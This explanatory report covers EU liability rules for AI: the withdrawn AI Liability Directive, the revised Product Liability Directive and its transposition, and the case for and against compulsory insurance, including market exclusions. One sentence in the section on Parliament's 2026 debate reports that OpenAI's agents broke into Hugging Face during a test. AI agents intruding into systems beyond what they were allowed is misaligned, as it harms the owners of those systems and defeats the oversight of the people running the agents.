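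According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, national governments showed little interest in the proposal, partly because the EU was already extending product liability to software. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it planned to withdraw the proposal, giving "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have played a part, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

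Parliament was divided. Axel Voss, who had written the 2020 resolution and was responsible for the directive, planned a draft report for June 2025 and a plenary vote in February 2026. His adviser Kai Zenner argued that the directive would cover risks such as discrimination, which product liability law does not adequately address, and would protect small firms from liability passed down by large technology companies. But in May 2025, the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee (IMCO) called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked for its rejection.

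IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states. Her argument resembles Li and Schütte's criticism, although withdrawing the proposal leaves the rules fragmented. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it on 6 October, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

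Parliament returned to the subject a year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules, and centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough. The Commission defended the withdrawal.

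A European company attacked in this way could not sue under product liability law, which covers only claims by individuals. The withdrawn directive would have covered the company's fault claim, but it might not have allowed a court to order disclosure, because a general-purpose model is not automatically a high-risk system.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Commission's other proposal, the revised Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

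Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, which ends the old dispute about programs supplied without a device. The directive also covers related services, meaning digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as a traffic data feed for a navigation system. If such a service makes a product defective, its supplier can be strictly liable alongside the product's manufacturer, provided the manufacturer controlled or authorised the service's integration. Liability can also arise from a faulty update or a missing security update while the manufacturer controls the software, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

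Victims can claim for medically recognised psychological harm, for lost or corrupted data, and for property damage of any amount, but still not for purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and causation, but courts can order defendants to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. Unlike Article 3 of the withdrawn proposal, this disclosure rule is not limited to high-risk AI. A court presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult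 to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The development risk defence survives, although the Expert Group had wanted to abolish it. The test now covers knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product, not only at the time of sale. Member states can depart from the defence within limits. Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will generally keep it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation.

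Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will be late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky reports. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so until a country passes its law, victims there depend on the old rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

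### What this means for Li's allocation

For developers, the revised directive comes close to what Li, Faure and Havu proposed. The development risk defence exempts them from liability for unforeseeable risks, and its new timing means their responsibility grows as knowledge advances.

The new presumptions make a defect easier to prove, as Li, Faure and Havu had wanted, but backend operators are only partly covered. Some of the services a self-driving car depends on, such as road management and public satellite navigation, may be outside the manufacturer's control and therefore outside the definition of a related service.

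National law still determines when frontend operators are at fault and whether an ultrahazardous use makes them strictly liable. This fits Li, Faure and Havu's preference for leaving such decisions to lawmakers who know the sector, but it also means that what a victim has to prove continues to differ between countries.

The misdiagnosed patient can therefore expect more legal help in suing the company that made the diagnostic tool, if the tool is new enough for the revised directive to apply. If sued, the company may have to hand over its logs, and a court may presume that the tool was defective. In a claim that the hospital supervised the tool badly or the doctor operated it wrongly, the patient still has to prove fault and causation under national law. EU data protection law gives patients a right to their own medical records, but with the proposal withdrawn, no EU rule equivalent to its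 Article 3 lets a court order the hospital to disclose the tool's logs for such a claim.

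## Compulsory insurance: the argument from 2022 to 2026

A liability rule helps victims only if the liable party can pay. To address this, Parliament proposed in 2020 to require operators of high-risk systems to hold liability insurance. Faure and Li agreed that the risk of insolvency can justify such a duty, but thought Parliament had applied it too broadly and allowed too few ways of meeting it.

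### Why a state might compel cover

Insolvency leaves victims unpaid. It also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. In a made-up example that does not come from Faure and Li, an operator with €1 million in assets runs a system with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing €10 million in harm. A precaution costing €30,000 a year would halve that chance.

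| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | €100,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Operator's expected payment under strict liability | €10,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |

The precaution is worth taking because it costs €30,000 and prevents €50,000 of expected harm. But it would reduce the operator's expected liability by only €5,000, so the operator doesn't take it. Fault-based liability fails here too, because the operator would save only €10,000 even if taking the precaution freed it from all liability.

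The operator is also unlikely to buy enough insurance by choice. Full cover would cost at least €100,000 a year, most of it for harm that victims would otherwise bear. As Faure and Li explain, a company in this position has reason to insure only up to the value of its own assets.

Suppose the law requires €10 million of cover and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is €100,000 without the precaution and €50,000 with it. The operator now pays €80,000 in total with the precaution and €100,000 without it, so it takes the precaution. The insurer could also refuse to cover operators that don't take the precaution.

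The premium also affects the activity level. An operator that earns €60,000 a year from the system would have run it uninsured but will now stop. That is the right outcome, because the system costs society €80,000 a year even with proper care.

All of this requires an insurer that can check what the operator does. If the insurer charges €100,000 whether or not the operator takes care, the operator saves nothing by taking care and has less incentive to do so than it had without insurance.

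### High risk and insolvency risk

Parliament attached the insurance duty to its high-risk list, which it had drawn up to decide who should be strictly liable. Faure and Li object that a system can be high-risk without threatening to bankrupt anyone. Their example is recruitment software, which the draft AI Act classed as high-risk. Such software can harm human dignity, but the resulting claims need not exceed what the liable party can pay. The example is more convincing for an employer than for a developer, who might face claims from thousands of applicants over the same flaw.

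Conversely, the robot waiter would probably not be on Parliament's list, but Faure and Li point out that damages for burning one or more guests could be huge. If the damages exceeded the restaurant's assets, there would be an argument for compulsory cover.

Faure and Li would therefore require evidence, for each type of technology, that it could cause serious damage and that the liable party might be unable to pay. Cars pass this test because they can cause severe injuries and many drivers have few assets. The test would also distinguish between parties that Li, Faure and Havu treat alike. A large cloud company can probably pay for the harm its service causes, while a start-up developing medical software may not be able to.

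Faure and Li contrast Parliament's confidence about AI with EU environmental law. Pollution has bankrupted operators and left victims without adequate compensation, yet the EU has no general requirement for polluters to guarantee that they can pay.

### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer pools many similar risks so it can predict total claims, even though it cannot predict who will have an accident. It calculates a basic premium by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size, normally estimating both from past claims. AI has little claims history, so an insurer may be unsure of the risk and add a margin to the premium or refuse cover.

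In the example above, if an insurer doubled the careful operator's premium to €100,000, the operator's total cost would rise to €130,000. The operator would then shut down a system worth €120,000 a year, although it costs society only €80,000.

Two further problems arise because customers know more about their own conduct than the insurer does. **Adverse selection** occurs when insurance mainly attracts those with the highest risks, which raises premiums and drives others away. **Moral hazard** is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurers respond by charging riskier customers more and attaching conditions to policies, but Faure and Li warn that checking a company's digital practices can be extremely expensive.

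A legal duty to insure could reduce adverse selection, because low-risk companies could no longer stay out of the pool, but it would not help insurers identify which companies were careful.

Insurers also have to predict what courts will order their customers to pay. Faure and Li expected difficulties with claims for immaterial harm, such as discrimination by an advertising system, and with the Expert Group's plan to abolish the development risk defence. They were especially concerned about reversing the burden of proving causation. A company would then have to prove that its system did not cause the harm, which may be as impossible as it is for the victim to prove that it did. The company could have to pay for losses that its system did not cause and that no amount of care would have prevented. Faure and Li think this could discourage innovation and make the risk uninsurable.

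None of the EU texts goes that far. The revised Product Liability Directive comes closest, but under it the claimant must still show that a causal link is likely before a court can presume it.

In their 2025 article on insurability, Li and Faure argue that the new EU rules can help insurers assess AI risks, but can also make those risks harder to foresee by adding legal and causal uncertainty, adverse selection and moral hazard. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), a study for the Geneva Association, an international body of insurers, Jia, Eling and Wang summarise the helpful features as clearer legal definitions, new obligations on companies, and presumptions of defect and causation.

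Presumptions of causation could help insurers even though a full reversal of the burden of proof would harm them, possibly because an insurer can better predict when its customers are likely to have to pay if a presumption has clear conditions. Insurers would lose that advantage if the conditions were vague.

### Other guarantees and a single policy

Parliament's draft accepted only insurance as financial security. Under such a rule, a company that cannot find an insurer cannot legally use its AI system. In Faure and Li's view, this would in effect make insurers the licensors of AI. Faure and Li would let companies use any adequate form of financial security.

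Alternatives to commercial insurance are common in other fields. Treaties on nuclear liability accept insurance or other financial security, and EU guidance on underground carbon dioxide storage lists bank guarantees, funds and letters of credit. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but paid enormous sums from its own resources. Shipowners share the cost of oil pollution through mutual associations.

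Many hospitals have similar arrangements for malpractice claims. Faure and Li suggest these could cover fatal mistakes by doctors who use AI diagnostic tools, because hospitals can monitor one another and share information more easily than an outside insurer. But a company's own reserves may be too small to cover claims, so an authority would have to check them. That authority would hold some of the licensing power that Faure and Li do not want insurers to have.

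Faure and Li also object to making every potentially liable party insure, because the costs add up. They prefer to attach the duty to one activity, as with motor insurance. Nobody may put a car on the road without liability cover. An injured person can claim directly from the car's insurer, which cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the policyholder broke the terms of the policy. The insurer can then try to recover the money from others, such as a software developer. Faure and Li say that in most countries these rules already apply to autonomous cars, so the victim does not have to work out whom to sue.

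That is too optimistic where the insured person is liable only for fault. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes, and a careful keeper may owe nothing if the software caused the crash. The restaurant guest would face the same gap under Li, Faure and Havu's rules. If a design error made the robot fall, compulsory cover for the restaurant owner's liability would not help the guest. Either the developer would have to provide the cover, or the robot's policy would have to include the developer's liability.

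Faure and Li suggest a guarantee fund for cases in which AI clearly caused the damage but nobody can tell which system did. They also argue that insurance can be compulsory without a cap on liability. The law could limit the amount a company must insure and leave its liability unlimited, whereas Parliament capped the compensation itself.

### The postponed decision and the insurers' objections

The AI Liability Directive would not have required anyone to buy insurance. Article 5 would have required the Commission to review the question five years after the deadline for national implementation, or about seven years after the directive took effect. The Commission would have considered whether to combine strict liability for some operators with mandatory insurance, as the European Parliament had suggested, and what cover insurers had developed by then.

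Member states would have had to supply data for this review. That was close to the evidence-based approach Faure and Li had asked for. The Commission gave up this plan for collecting evidence when it withdrew the directive.

Insurance Europe, a federation whose members represent about 95 per cent of European premium income, called in January 2025 for the proposed directive's withdrawal and opposed mandatory insurance even after a review. It argued that compulsory cover works only if the risks are similar and there is enough data, competition and reinsurance (insurance for insurers), and said that AI is too varied to meet these conditions. It also warned that insured companies might take less care, and that authorities have no equivalent of a vehicle register to show which AI operators need cover. Its earlier *Key messages on the EC proposal on AILD* made the same basic objection.

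Insurers have an interest in choosing their customers and setting their own terms, although a mandate would also bring them business. Their point about missing data is more credible because Faure and Li reached the same conclusion independently. The warning about carelessness is a weaker objection to compulsion, since moral hazard also affects voluntary insurance. Faure and Li think an insurer that controls moral hazard can make an insolvent company more careful.

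They disagree mainly on the policy conclusion. Insurance Europe rejects compulsory insurance for a field as varied as AI, while Faure and Li would accept it for a particular technology if there were evidence of an insolvency problem and enough financial security were available.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people involved in buying business insurance, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90 per cent wanted cover for risks from generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. Companies that used generative AI often or had suffered severe failures were more interested in cover, which may be a sign of adverse selection.

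Fewer than 40 per cent of the smallest companies would pay 10 per cent more, compared with over 70 per cent of medium and large ones. The insolvency argument implies this pattern, because small companies tend to have fewer assets to protect. But Jia and colleagues explain it differently, suggesting that small companies are more sensitive to cost and see less risk. The survey also included only businesses that already bought insurance, so it provides little evidence about those most likely to leave victims unpaid.

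Jia and colleagues then assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability. According to the Geneva Association, the biggest obstacles are the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap between insurers and customers. Jia and colleagues consider traditional AI, such as systems that classify data for a narrow purpose, much easier to insure than generative AI. This supports Faure and Li's demand for separate decisions about different technologies.

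Meanwhile, insurers in the United States have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites April 2026 news coverage reporting that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests for such exclusions. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse a claim merely because someone alleged that AI was involved.

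An insurer may not use the exclusion even after it is approved. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, wants a more nuanced approach. In Britain, some insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

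CSIS also uses a chart by the broker Aon to show how little is covered. The chart compares 14 kinds of AI-related loss with eight types of policy, and about 80 per cent of the combinations are excluded. That percentage exaggerates the gap because it includes combinations no one would expect to be covered, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy. Product and general liability policies still offered cover for physical injury and property damage, the harms most relevant to the robot waiter and the self-driving car.

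The exclusions make Faure and Li's warning about licensing more persuasive. If Parliament's duty had become law and European insurers had adopted similar exclusions, operators of listed systems might have had to stop using them. Specialist insurers do offer AI policies, but CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Large AI companies already rely on other forms of financial security. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks, far less than the claims against it. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both have reportedly considered setting up captives, insurance companies that a business owns and funds to cover its own risks. This fits Faure and Li's prediction that new risks often need alternatives to ordinary insurance, but a captive cannot solve the insolvency problem if the company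 has little money to put into it.

Insurers are particularly worried about one model failing in thousands of businesses at once. Pooling relies on accidents being mostly independent, so that premiums from customers without claims pay for the others, and it fails if everyone claims together. The developers of widely used models may therefore be the companies whose potential liabilities most exceed their assets, and the ones insurers are least able to cover. Faure and Li would make cover compulsory only where the danger of insolvency is real and enough financial security is available, so their conditions give no easy answer for these developers.

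Governments have dealt with similar problems by covering part of the loss, as the United States agreed to do in 1957 for nuclear accidents. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for AI companies to carry compulsory liability insurance like that required for nuclear plants, partly because insurers would then examine the companies' safety. CSIS favours a government backstop for catastrophic losses but notes that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, whereas AI models run inside countless business processes.

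Insurers also may not make AI companies more careful. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who conclude that cyber insurance largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little of policyholders, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. If AI insurers behaved the same way, compulsory cover would still compensate victims, but it would not produce the precaution in the example above.

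### When strict liability costs victims more

Many scholars favour strict liability for businesses that supply AI because fault and defects are so hard to prove. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026), a law professor at New York University, argues that they overlook the cost of insuring the same injury twice. Many victims already have health insurance. If the supplier's liability insurance also covers their injuries, customers pay for the extra cover through higher prices.

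Suppose strict liability makes a product safer, and a customer values the added safety at €10 a year. It also adds €25 to the product's price, because the supplier must insure medical costs that her health policy already covers. If her health premium stays the same, she is €15 worse off.

This mainly affects the broadest part of Li's position, strict liability for developers and backend operators. Li, Faure and Havu's model omits the cost of running two layers of insurance. Strict liability would prevent little harm when applied to a company that supplies maps to robot vacuum cleaners, so even a modest insurance cost could outweigh the benefit. They limit the problem by preferring fault-based liability for most frontend operators.

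The argument is weaker for dangerous activities, where the safety gains may be large enough to justify the insurance costs. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot may also never have bought anything from the company, so mostly other people would pay the higher prices.

How much duplication there is also depends on national insurance systems. A health insurer that can recover its payments from the liable party can charge lower premiums, although recovering the money also costs money. Insurers that had taken over a victim's rights could have used the withdrawn directive's rules on evidence. Compulsory cover would add to the duplication wherever companies had gone without insurance, but it would also pay for losses that a victim's own policy leaves out, such as pain or lost earnings.
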